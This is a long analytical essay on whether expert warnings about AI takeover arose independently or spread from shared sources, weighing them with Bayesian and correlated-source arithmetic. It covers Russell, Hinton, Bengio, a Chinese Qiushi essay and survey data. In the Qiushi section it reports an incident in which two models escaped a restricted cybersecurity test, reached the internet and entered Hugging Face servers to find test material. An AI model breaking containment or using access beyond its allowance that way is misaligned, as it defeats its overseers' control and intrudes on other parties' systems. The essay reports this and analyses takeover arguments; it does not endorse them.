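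The first edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, from 1995, had a section called "What if we do succeed?". Russell asked this before Bostrom or Yudkowsky had published anything on the subject, so the question did not come from them. Asking it did not involve any of the component claims, but the third edition, published at the end of 2009, made some of them. An old Wikipedia article, *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, quotes that edition's statement that superintelligence "might mean the end of the human race". In the same discussion, Russell and Norvig cited Good, Vinge, Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Good's influence on Russell's view of self-improvement is documented.

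Russell is best known for claiming that machines will pursue a badly specified objective at people's expense. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and usually quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose put into a machine. As with Wiener's mention of Butler, the citation doesn't show where Russell got the idea. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had made similar points in works he cited in 2009.

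Russell could also have come to his worry about objectives through his own technical work. In 1998 he proposed a method for inferring someone's goal from their behaviour, which he first presented as a tool for studying animals and people. A researcher who has tried to infer goals this way knows how hard they are to write down. Russell later built on this work in his proposed remedy, a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and keeps learning from what they do. The remedy is clearly his own, but the origin of the worry remains undetermined.

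By 2014 Russell was in direct contact with the network. That spring he signed a newspaper article on the dangers of superintelligent machines with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* early enough to endorse it. Others then adopted the concern from him. Judea Pearl, an equally distinguished AI researcher, acknowledged this influence more openly than most authors do, writing in an endorsement of Russell's 2019 book that it had "made me a convert".

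### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind present-day AI, both announced in 2023 that they had changed their minds about its dangers. Both already knew the argument. In 2015 *The New Yorker* described a conversation between Hinton and Bostrom at a meeting in London, in which Hinton said he expected the kind of AI that worried Bostrom to arrive no earlier than 2070. Bengio wrote in 2023 that he had come across the arguments years earlier but had not taken them to heart.

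Hinton changed his mind about how good digital machines are at learning. He told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. In interviews that spring, he explained that a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers. Thousands of identical copies can each train on different material and then pool their changes to those numbers, so every copy quickly gains what all of them have learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which carry very little at a time. Language models then also seemed to know far more than any person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, which suggested that their learning method might be better than the brain's.

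Hinton had reached this view while working at Google on low-power hardware that would learn in a more brain-like way, with each device's knowledge tied to its own circuits. Such devices could not share what they learned by copying numbers, and he came to think this a serious disadvantage. Vinge, Bostrom and Good did not base their warnings on that research, so Hinton has separate evidence for the claim that machines may soon surpass people, even though many others had made it first.

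Hinton's claim about control is less original. He argued that a machine able to set itself intermediate goals would find that gaining more control helps with almost anything. Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom had popularised it by the time Hinton talked to him. The argument takes only a few steps, so Hinton could have thought of it himself, but he more likely borrowed it.

Bengio's account is similar. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, surprised him, and he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years. In his May 2023 essay on how rogue AI systems might arise, he uses the language of instrumental goals, which suggests the influence of Omohundro and Bostrom. He expected machines to become capable sooner because of his work with neural networks, but his explanation of why they might be dangerous came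 largely from the existing literature.

Hinton's and Bengio's warnings also can't count as independent of each other. The two had been close colleagues for about two decades, changed their minds within months of each other, and were reacting to the same few systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and remained unworried.

### Money and meetings after 2014

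A researcher who voiced the concern in 2005 might never have met anyone from the network. That became much less plausible for leading AI researchers after the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others founded in 2014, began bringing the groups together. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico with Bostrom, Russell, Elon Musk and the heads of the AI company DeepMind. It then published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial, which Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed. The research agenda attached to the letter cited two literatures that had developed separately, one including Good and Bostrom and the other Weld and Etzioni.

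The institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. Bengio and LeCun both gave talks, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil were among the guests. The institute adopted a principle only if at least 90% of those voting agreed with it. One of the 23 adopted principles calls for strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. Anyone who took part had therefore come across Good's claim by 2017 at the latest. LeCun attended but did not accept the claim, so knowing about it did not always lead to agreement.

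Musk gave the institute $10 million in January 2015, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Some people who received such funding were already concerned, so the money helped spread their concern but did not cause it. Weld received a grant 21 years after his paper with Etzioni. Russell, who had been warning publicly about superintelligent machines since 2013, also received one, and in 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave more than $5 million to start his research centre at Berkeley. Rees's book was already nine years old in 2012, when he co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had convinced.

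In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's institute in Montreal $2.4 million for research on AI safety, six years before he publicly changed his mind. The grant probably exposed him and his students to the arguments, so his warning can't be counted as independent. The money doesn't seem to have bought his opinion, though, because he issued no warning during those six years, and the reason he then gave dated from the previous winter. Hinton is not known to have had any such support before 2023. He worked for Google, which had no obvious interest in his raising an alarm, and he left before speaking out.

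Grants also affected people who had not warned about AI before receiving one. Doctoral students who entered the field in 2018 on safety fellowships may have excellent reasons for their concern, but most of them got their funding, reading and colleagues at the same time, so nobody could tell which persuaded them. For this generation, historians should presume a common source unless a dated record shows otherwise.

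The new institutions also compiled lists of experts who agreed. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, recommended one by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander included only prestigious researchers who had made "multiple strong statements" in support of a near-term singularity or extreme risk. This was a reasonable way to achieve his aim of showing that such researchers existed, but it doesn't show how common they were among all researchers, or how many had come to the view through each other.

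### The *Qiushi* essay

Working in a different language and political system might protect an author from influence better than working in a different profession. On 16 November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

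The essay names no source for these claims, and China had reasons to reject them. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that two months earlier China had dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, but on either reading the Party's theorists had no wish to please Silicon Valley.

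But the arguments had been available in Chinese for years. A translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2015 and one of Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2020. From October 2023 Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao took part in a series of dialogues on AI safety held in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In 2024 Yao, Hinton, Bengio and Russell were co-authors of an article in *Science* on extreme risks from AI.

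News of a warning can travel even faster. In April 2025 a Chinese summary of *AI 2027*, an American forecast, one version of which ends with machines taking over, came out within a day of the original. Cowhig's (2026) translation, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, shows that in September 2026 the *Global Times* took two days to pick up an American report in which three Anthropic researchers warned that AI might destroy humanity. The following month, the AI safety organiser Nicolas Miailhe gave an interview to a Chinese news site at a forum in Xiong'an. *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: If AI had a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"; Zhang Yong 张勇, 2026) records him attributing the 20% figure to Hinton and Bengio. The *Qiushi* essay appeared three weeks later.

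The best evidence of contact comes from *Qiushi* itself. In July 2026 its website published Zhong Yan's commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (钟言, 2026). Zhong retold the paper-clip story, credited it to Bostrom, and quoted Hinton's estimate, given in Shanghai in 2025, of a 10 to 20% chance that AI would escape control completely. Zhong also quoted LeCun's objection that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. The organisation that published the November essay had therefore published the paper-clip story, the chain's most recognisable example, four months earlier.

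The two articles also share whole phrases about building legal, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. Both quote a speech that Xi Jinping gave in July, and official writing in China repeats approved wording. A common source is therefore enough to explain the match, and the shared phrases don't show that Qing copied Zhong.

Qing's term for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, is a more specific clue, but its meaning is uncertain. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst". A rough calculation with illustrative figures suggests that, with access this good, borrowing is probable on either reading. Suppose that easy access alone makes borrowing three times as likely as independence. If the term translates Good's phrase, it might be five times as probable in a borrowed passage as in an independent one, which raises the odds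 of borrowing to 15 to 1, or 94%. If it only means a burst of progress, it might be 1.5 times as probable, which gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

Qing may still have had newer evidence than Bostrom did. Zhong's commentary was about an incident OpenAI had disclosed that month, in which two of its models broke out of a restricted cybersecurity test. The models gained access to the internet, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and entered its servers to look for it. Qing did not say which signs of escape the essay referred to, but this incident would be an obvious one. It gives a Chinese author evidence that Good never had, but Western authors have the same evidence, and all of them depend on OpenAI's account.

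Chinese officials were also working on the problem before the autumn's headlines. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. This makes it unlikely that *Qiushi* was only reacting to those researchers, but it doesn't establish a separate origin, because the preparations followed years of translations and dialogues.

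On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website ran the warning again, almost word for word, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). This version had a different byline, but the two people credited with planning it had also edited Zhong's July commentary. Someone searching for Chinese warnings could easily count the essay and its abridgement as two warnings.

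### The later verdicts

No later author reaches the fourth step, well-supported independence, on any claim in the table. Weld and Etzioni come closest. The table has the same layout as the one for the early authors.

| Pair | Component claim shared | Contact | Citation | Place on the scale | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and Lukasiewicz | Machines may surpass people | None known | Repeats Good's opening sentence | Documented borrowing | High |
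| Good and Vinge | Improvement may feed on itself | None known | Long quotation in 1993 | Documented borrowing | High |
| Good and Vinge | Switching it off or confining it may fail | None known | Only Good's 1965 paper, which lacks the claim | Undetermined | Moderate; leans towards independence |
| Asimov and Weld and Etzioni | A machine may do harm while obeying orders | None known | Yes, in the title | Documented borrowing | High |
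| Wiener and Weld and Etzioni | A machine may carry out its instructions in unwanted ways | None known | None | Undetermined | Moderate; leans towards independence |
| Moravec and Joy | Machines may displace people | None known; met Kurzweil in 1998 | Yes | Documented borrowing | High |
| Moravec and Leslie | Machines may displace people | None known | Leslie mentions people who welcome it | Probable borrowing | Moderate |
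| Vinge and Rees | Machines may surpass people; Rees doubtful | None known | Yes, as "visionary fringe" | Documented borrowing | High |
| Rees and Posner | Machines may displace people | None known | Posner discusses Rees's book | Probable borrowing | Moderate |
| Good and Russell | Improvement may feed on itself | None known | Yes, in the textbook | Documented borrowing | High |
| Wiener and Russell | A machine may carry out its instructions in unwanted ways | None; Wiener died in 1964 | Yes, often | Undetermined | Moderate; leans towards borrowing |
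| Bostrom and Hinton | Machines may take control | Talked in 2015 | None known | Probable borrowing | Moderate |
| Bostrom and Bengio | Machines may take control | Asilomar, 2017 | Shared terms, such as instrumental goals | Probable borrowing | Fairly high |
| Hinton and Bengio | Machines may soon surpass people | Colleagues for about two decades | Not informative | Undetermined | High |
| Good and Qing Yuan | Improvement may feed on itself | Indirect, through translations and dialogues | None; *Qiushi*'s website named Bostrom in July | Probable borrowing | Moderate |

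## Evidential weight: how much agreement adds

Hinton probably borrowed the argument that machines would seek control, but he had his own reasons for thinking that they would soon be clever enough to take it. His agreement therefore adds more to the case than if he had only repeated Bostrom, but less than if he had reached the same conclusion without knowing the debate. The odds rule that helps historians test for borrowing can also be used to work out how much each author adds, by changing the hypothesis to "the warning is sound".

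### Four authors or one

Suppose a reader gives the warning a 10% chance of being sound, which means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an author who considers warnings of this sort endorses 60% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.30, or 2, so one endorsement raises the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. If four such authors endorse the warning independently, their ratios multiply:

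1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16/9

The probability is then 16/25, or 64%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 warnings that look equally credible at the start, 100 are sound and 900 are not. The first author endorses 60 of the sound warnings and 270 of the unsound ones. Of those, the second endorses 36 sound and 81 unsound, the third about 22 and 24, and the fourth about 13 and 7. Each author endorses a larger share of the sound warnings than of the unsound ones, so the sound ones are a majority after the fourth author.

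If the other three authors only repeat the first, they endorse the same 60 sound and 270 unsound warnings, and the probability stays at 18%. The ratios multiply only if the authors have separate evidence.

Independence can't make up for poor judgment, though. If each author endorsed 36% of sound warnings and 30% of unsound ones, the ratio would be only 1.2, and four independent authors would raise the probability to just 19%. Together, they would provide about as much evidence as one author with a ratio of 2.

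### Sources that overlap

Most groups lie somewhere between four separate sources and one source repeated four times. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources an overlapping group is worth. Let n sources estimate the same quantity, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one source's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. The effective number of sources is

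n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from comparing two averages. If each source's error has variance σ², the average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. The average of n overlapping estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which is larger because errors in the same direction don't cancel. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

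Ten sources with ρ = 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no number of such sources counts as more than about 3.3 independent ones. The last column of the table is calculated from the reader's 10% and the likelihood ratio of 2 raised to the power of the effective number.

| ρ | Ten sources are worth | Any number are worth at most | Probability after ten agree |
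|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit | 99% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 18% |

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found that one more correlated expert usually adds very little under this formula. With ρ = 0.3, an eleventh source raises the effective number of sources from 2.70 to 2.75.

An outsider can add much more evidence than another colleague. Nine colleagues whose errors are correlated at ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 1.55 independent sources. A tenth colleague would raise this to 1.56, while an equally accurate stranger whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.55.

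The formula assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), that all sources are equally accurate, and that every pair is equally correlated. Authors who warned about machines don't fit these assumptions well. Hinton and Bengio were close colleagues reacting to the same systems, while Weld and Etzioni had written about software agents nearly thirty years earlier, so no single ρ can describe all four. The formula also applies to numerical estimates, but most warnings are closer to a yes or no. The percentages in the table are exact only if every source reports the same number and the other assumptions hold.

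Even so, the formula gives a sense of how quickly overlap reduces the value of a crowd. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models why experts' judgments resemble each other. One of its examples is a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many advertising pages it would sell. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies cited in the paper found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Accurate forecasters agree partly because they are right, so their errors may be less correlated than their judgments. If the errors at *Time* had been as correlated as the forecasts, the thirteen people would have been worth about 1.6 independent forecasters.

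For warnings about machines, we can only guess ρ. Measuring it would require many predictions from the same people and their outcomes. The staff at *Time* could compare their forecasts with actual sales, but the writers who predicted a machine takeover mostly made one prediction each, about something that has not happened. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested how well people judge correlations and found that training and experience with the variables both helped somewhat, but nobody has comparable experience of machine takeovers. After the same ten warnings, a reader who guesses that ρ is 0.1 will end up at 81%, and one who guesses 0.6 will end up at 25%.

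### What a follower adds

The formula uses a single number for overlap, whether it comes from blind copying or from two careful people reading the same book. In a 2001 article on which experts to trust, the philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated blind copying with an imagined guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more about the truth by counting the followers.

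Goldman proved this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, and write X and Y for the facts that two people believe it. Their combined ratio is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. The same is true if Y adopts only 40% of X's beliefs, with no tendency to pick the true ones, because the ratio is then 0.40/0.40, which is also 1.

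Y's agreement with X adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman described two ways this can happen. Y may reach the belief independently of X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and accept the claim only after finding that they fail.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who depend on others for a belief can still add evidential weight if they judge for themselves. Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* that Lackey distinguished people who parrot a source from those who rely on it autonomously, which includes assessing its reliability and watching for evidence against it. In her view, people who parrot a source add nothing because they are irrational, not simply because they depend on someone else.

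Barnett illustrates the difference with two students in a logic exam. Chad copies Beth's answer but checks it, and if it contains a mistake, he has a 50% chance of finding and correcting it. If we assume he never changes a right answer, he agrees with Beth whenever she is right and in half the cases where she is wrong, a ratio of 1/0.5, or 2. His agreement therefore adds as much evidence as the second independent author did in the opening example, even though he copied Beth. If his checking never led him to change an answer, his agreement would add nothing.

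This example satisfies Goldman's condition, so it is an objection to the slogan that dependent opinions don't count, not to his mathematics. A harder case is someone who never checks the answer but has checked the person who gave it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejected Goldman's principle as a general rule. According to Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* ("Disagreement and Deference to Experts"), Coady pointed out that people who trust a weather forecaster may be bad at meteorology but good judges of meteorologists. Barnett answers that the added weight comes from their favourable opinion of the forecaster, and that once we know about that opinion, we learn nothing more when they repeat the forecast.

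By Barnett's own test, a second opinion adds nothing if anyone could have been certain in advance that it would match the first, even if the two people never met. He imagines millions of isolated people who all judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using one rule that works 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's judgment. But an unpredictable opinion can also add nothing. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it lands on six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure what he will write, but his answer adds no evidence because the roll is unrelated to which answer is correct.

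These distinctions help in weighing the agreement of people who took up the warning late. Judea Pearl credited Russell's book with converting him, and since he was well able to reject its argument, his agreement gives some support to Russell's reasoning. Bengio knew the arguments for years before he accepted them. LeCun heard them at the same conference and never accepted them. Evidently AI researchers who heard the arguments could still reject them, which makes Bengio's conversion more informative. LeCun's refusal is also evidence against the warning. The agreement of a student on an AI safety fellowship adds much less, since almost anybody could have predicted that the student would be worried about AI.

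The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, when nobody knows whether two experts influenced each other, they should be treated as independent until someone shows otherwise. Goldman replied that two people in one field very often share an influence even if neither affected the other. He did think that a presumption of partial independence could be reasonable for scientists, because outsiders can expect them to criticise each other's work.

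### Counting both sides

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries that decide by majority vote. He assumed that every juror has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, among juries with an odd number of members, larger ones are more likely to reach the right verdict, and their reliability approaches certainty as they grow. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a jury of three, 75% in a jury of eleven, and about 98% in a jury of 101.

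Votes can fail the independence condition even when no voter has influenced another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a "tempting mistake" to think otherwise. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses. Suppose the evidence is good in 80% of trials, where each juror is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each juror is right only 20% of the time. On average, a juror is right in 60% of trials. A huge jury will be right in only about 80% of them, because it is almost certain to be wrong whenever the evidence misleads.

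*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) uses jury theorems to show that a majority remains more reliable than its average member as long as the members depend on each other only moderately. The fact that members of a consensus talk to each other is therefore not enough, alone, to dismiss it.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to the votes of the whole jury, including votes to acquit. If jurors are right 60% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, each guilty vote multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and each innocent vote divides them by 1.5. Ten guilty votes and no innocent votes multiply the odds by about 58, but ten guilty votes and eight innocent votes multiply them by only 2.25. A list of people who warned about machines includes only the equivalent of the guilty votes, so its readers have to guess how many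 people disagreed.

### Ten false alarms

Counting only the people who raised an alarm, and leaving out those who considered the question and didn't, can create the appearance of consensus. Suppose that 1,000 people thought seriously about future machines, the machines are in fact harmless, and each person had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm anyway. We would expect ten false alarms. A historian could then collect ten sincere but mistaken warnings from people who had never heard of each other.

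The weight of the ten warnings also depends on how many there would have been if the danger were real. Suppose each person would then have had a 2% chance of giving a warning, compared with 1% if the machines are harmless. Each warning has a likelihood ratio of 2, so ten of them, taken alone, would raise the reader's probability of danger from 10% to 99%. But 990 people gave no warning, and each of them was slightly more likely to stay silent if the machines are harmless (99%) than if they are dangerous (98%). Over 990 people, these small differences add up to more than the effect of the warnings. Exactly ten warnings among 1,000 people are about 23 times as probable if the machines are harmless, so the reader's probability of danger should fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

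If only 100 people had thought about the question, the same ten warnings would raise the probability to 98%. With these invented figures, ten warnings raise the probability if fewer than about 690 people thought about the question, and lower it if more did. Nobody knows how many people thought about the future of machines before 1970, so a historian can't tell from the number of known warnings alone whether they raise or lower the probability.

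A reader raised a version of this problem in 2012, in the comments on Muehlhauser's timeline, which he posted as lukeprog. The reader told him not to forget the sceptics, supposedly the vast majority of qualified people, and wrote that he was creating "a cherry picked set". Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the fear of AI, or the idea of an intelligence explosion, before 1993, when his timeline ends. The reader answered by asking who had criticised God before believers began promoting the notion, and argued that people don't usually attack an idea before it becomes popular, but just express other opinions. Muehlhauser repeated that he would like to hear of any criticism from before 1993, and another commenter urged the reader to take the request as genuine.

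The timeline omits two critics, Samuel in 1960 and Bowden in 1962, and it also omits Wiener. Two critics don't establish that most qualified people were sceptical, as the reader claimed without evidence. But the reader was right that a shortage of published criticism is not a sign of agreement.

### Silence and dismissal

Some people who said nothing about dangerous machines may never have considered the question, and their silence is not evidence either way. Others may have considered the danger and found it too silly to mention, or worried about it but kept quiet for fear of ridicule. Only the people who considered the question belong among the 1,000 in the example, and the surviving records rarely show who they were.

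An explicit dismissal is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose that 40% of those who consider the warning come to believe it if it is sound and 20% if it is not, and that one believer in twenty publishes a warning. These rates give the 2% and 1% used above. If someone considers the warning and rejects it when asked, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. If they consider it and publish nothing, the ratio is 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. One considered rejection therefore weighs as much as about 28 silences.

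Dismissals need the same tests as warnings. Ten engineers who say that anybody can pull out the plug may all be repeating one person. An author's interests matter too. Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers, and had reason to reassure the public about them. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. People whose income depends on public alarm about AI have reason to encourage it.

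A dismissal also counts only against the component claims its author rejected. Samuel's dismissal counts against the claim that machines may take control, but not against the claim that they could improve each other, which he accepted as possible.

### Who has heard the arguments

Even an expert who answers a direct question may not have considered the warning before. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, on how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about self-preserving machines. Only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. A third had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values.

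Experts' opinions are hard to count because learning the arguments makes people better judges of them but worse evidence that the idea occurs to people separately. An expert who has never met Bostrom's argument is independent of him but has not judged his reasoning, so her "no" is closer to having no opinion than to a considered rejection. An expert who knows the argument well may have judged it carefully, but if she agrees with it, she no longer counts as an independent discoverer.

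Most of the experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Some therefore accepted a similar conclusion without knowing the technical argument. They may have worked it out for themselves or picked it up from films and colleagues, but the survey had no question about how they reached it.

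Experts who knew more about AI safety also tended to be more worried, but only slightly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and −0.30 with the belief that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Squared, these correlations mean that familiarity accounts for about 5% and 9% of the variation in opinion. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But worry could equally lead to familiarity, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, and they may have produced part of the correlation.

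To test whether exposure changes minds, Field gave each participant one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news story about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Participants also read for only a few minutes, which is a poor substitute for studying an argument.

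Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. A larger survey with a better response rate would reduce this problem, but it still would not show how well the experts distinguish good arguments from bad ones. To test that, a researcher could give half of them the full argument and the other half a version with a hidden flaw. If both groups were equally likely to be persuaded, their agreement would be no evidence that the argument is sound, however many of them agreed.

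## Shared error: how many people can reach the same false conclusion

In 1963 Merton wrote that multiples "confirm the truth of the discovery", but acknowledged in brackets that people had occasionally reached errors independently. He gave no examples there and did not say how often this happens.

Merton regarded duplicated research as a form of insurance. A system without backups fails when one part fails, so there is "safety as well as truth in numbers" when several people make the same discovery. But duplication protects only against faults that occur separately. A hospital's second generator, for example, doesn't help if both generators run on the same contaminated fuel.

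### How scientists have gone wrong together

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli drew a network of long straight lines on Mars. Other astronomers later drew similar lines, including two in Nice who used one of the largest telescopes of the day, and the American Percival Lowell argued that intelligent beings had dug canals to water a dying planet. Mars has no canals, and since the later observers could have seen Schiaparelli's maps, they may have drawn what they expected to see.

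Two Englishmen, Evans and Maunder, tested whether people with no expectations would draw the lines too. Their 1903 paper, *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars*, describes how they showed pictures of the planet to boys at a school in Greenwich. The boys were mostly between twelve and fourteen and knew nothing about what Mars looked like or the dispute over it. They sat at different distances from the picture, usually about twenty at a time, and Evans and Maunder told them to draw only what they were sure they could see.

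One of the pictures was based on a drawing by Schiaparelli, with small irregular marks scattered in place of his canals. The boys drew canals anyway, and twelve of these roughly matched canals on the astronomers' charts. Boys at the front could begin to see the marks as they really were. Those sitting 23 to 26 feet away drew about four canals each, and those at 37 feet, where the small marks had almost no effect, averaged just over one. The illusion was strongest just beyond the distance at which a boy could make out the details, because the eye joins marks into a line when it cannot separate them.

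The boys who drew the main features most accurately also tended to draw the most canals, so carelessness was not the problem. Three boys drew the same canal, although it was not in the picture or, apparently, on Schiaparelli's maps. On the whole, the boys agreed more about the canals than about the broad features that were really there, so someone who judged the drawings by how well they matched would have trusted the canals more than the real features.

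Evans and Maunder also gave eleven boys a picture with real lines on it, and ten of them drew the lines without hesitation. A thin line is much easier to see than a dot of the same width. They argued that if Mars had such canals, every observer would see them and there would be no controversy. The astronomers who saw no canals were therefore important evidence, but a list of people who had seen canals would have left them out. Observers with better telescopes drew fewer canals. In 1965 the spacecraft Mariner 4 sent back pictures of a barren, cratered surface.

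Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley discovered oxygen independently and shared a mistake about it. *Discovering Oxygen* (Salvi, 2021) reports that Scheele, a Swedish pharmacist, produced the gas in 1771–72 by heating a manganese ore in concentrated sulphuric acid. Priestley produced it in England in 1774. Scheele's laboratory notes predate Priestley's work, and Scheele's book did not appear until 1777, so there is good evidence that they worked separately.

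Both also believed in phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from things when they burned. Priestley called the new gas "dephlogisticated air", meaning air that had lost its phlogiston and could therefore soak up more from a flame. Scheele thought that heat was a compound of the gas and phlogiston. Burning substances actually take in oxygen, and phlogiston does not exist. Another chemist trained in the same theory would probably have agreed with them about both the gas and phlogiston, but that agreement would have been good evidence only for the gas.

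Scheele was a careful experimenter. He once left a sulphur compound in a closed bottle for two weeks, and 6 of the 20 ounces of air disappeared. He asked whether phlogiston had entered the remaining air and compressed it. If so, that air should have been heavier than ordinary air, but when he weighed it, it was lighter. A negative weight for phlogiston could have explained the result, but Salvi quotes him as doubting this, because a substance must weigh something. Scheele rejected the idea that phlogiston had compressed the air, but he kept the phlogiston theory. He correctly concluded that air is a mixture of two gases, and he described one of them as the gas that attracts phlogiston.

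Chemists abandoned phlogiston after a rival theory explained the same experiments better. The Science History Institute's *Joseph Priestley* recounts that Priestley demonstrated oxygen to a group of French chemists a few months after isolating it, and that they used his insights to build a new theory of combustion.

Two people can also share a mistake and still be right about the main point. In 1845 and 1846, John Couch Adams in Cambridge and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris separately calculated that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Both relied on Bode's law, a rule of thumb about the spacing of the planets, so both put the new planet much too far from the sun. Because their predictions agreed, George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, urged the Cambridge observatory to search. Astronomers in Berlin were the first to confirm by telescope that the planet existed. They found Neptune in less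 than an hour, within one degree of where Le Verrier had told them to look.

### Debunking the worry about machines

A debunking explanation of a belief is one that works equally well whether or not the belief is true. For example, the eye's habit of joining dots could explain why people drew canals on Mars whether or not Mars had any. If a similar habit of mind explains the warnings about AI, the number of people who gave them is no evidence either way about whether machines are dangerous.

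Some people attribute warnings about AI to a shared error. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records two speakers who blamed a century of robot-takeover fiction for teaching people to see a takeover as the logical next step. Another speaker attributed the fear to men's anxiety about their status. The paper also records an argument that the warnings resemble a new religion because believers make up a mechanism when asked for one. That charge is unfair to Good, who published a mechanism in 1959, and to Wiener, who published one in 1960, whether or not their reasoning was correct.

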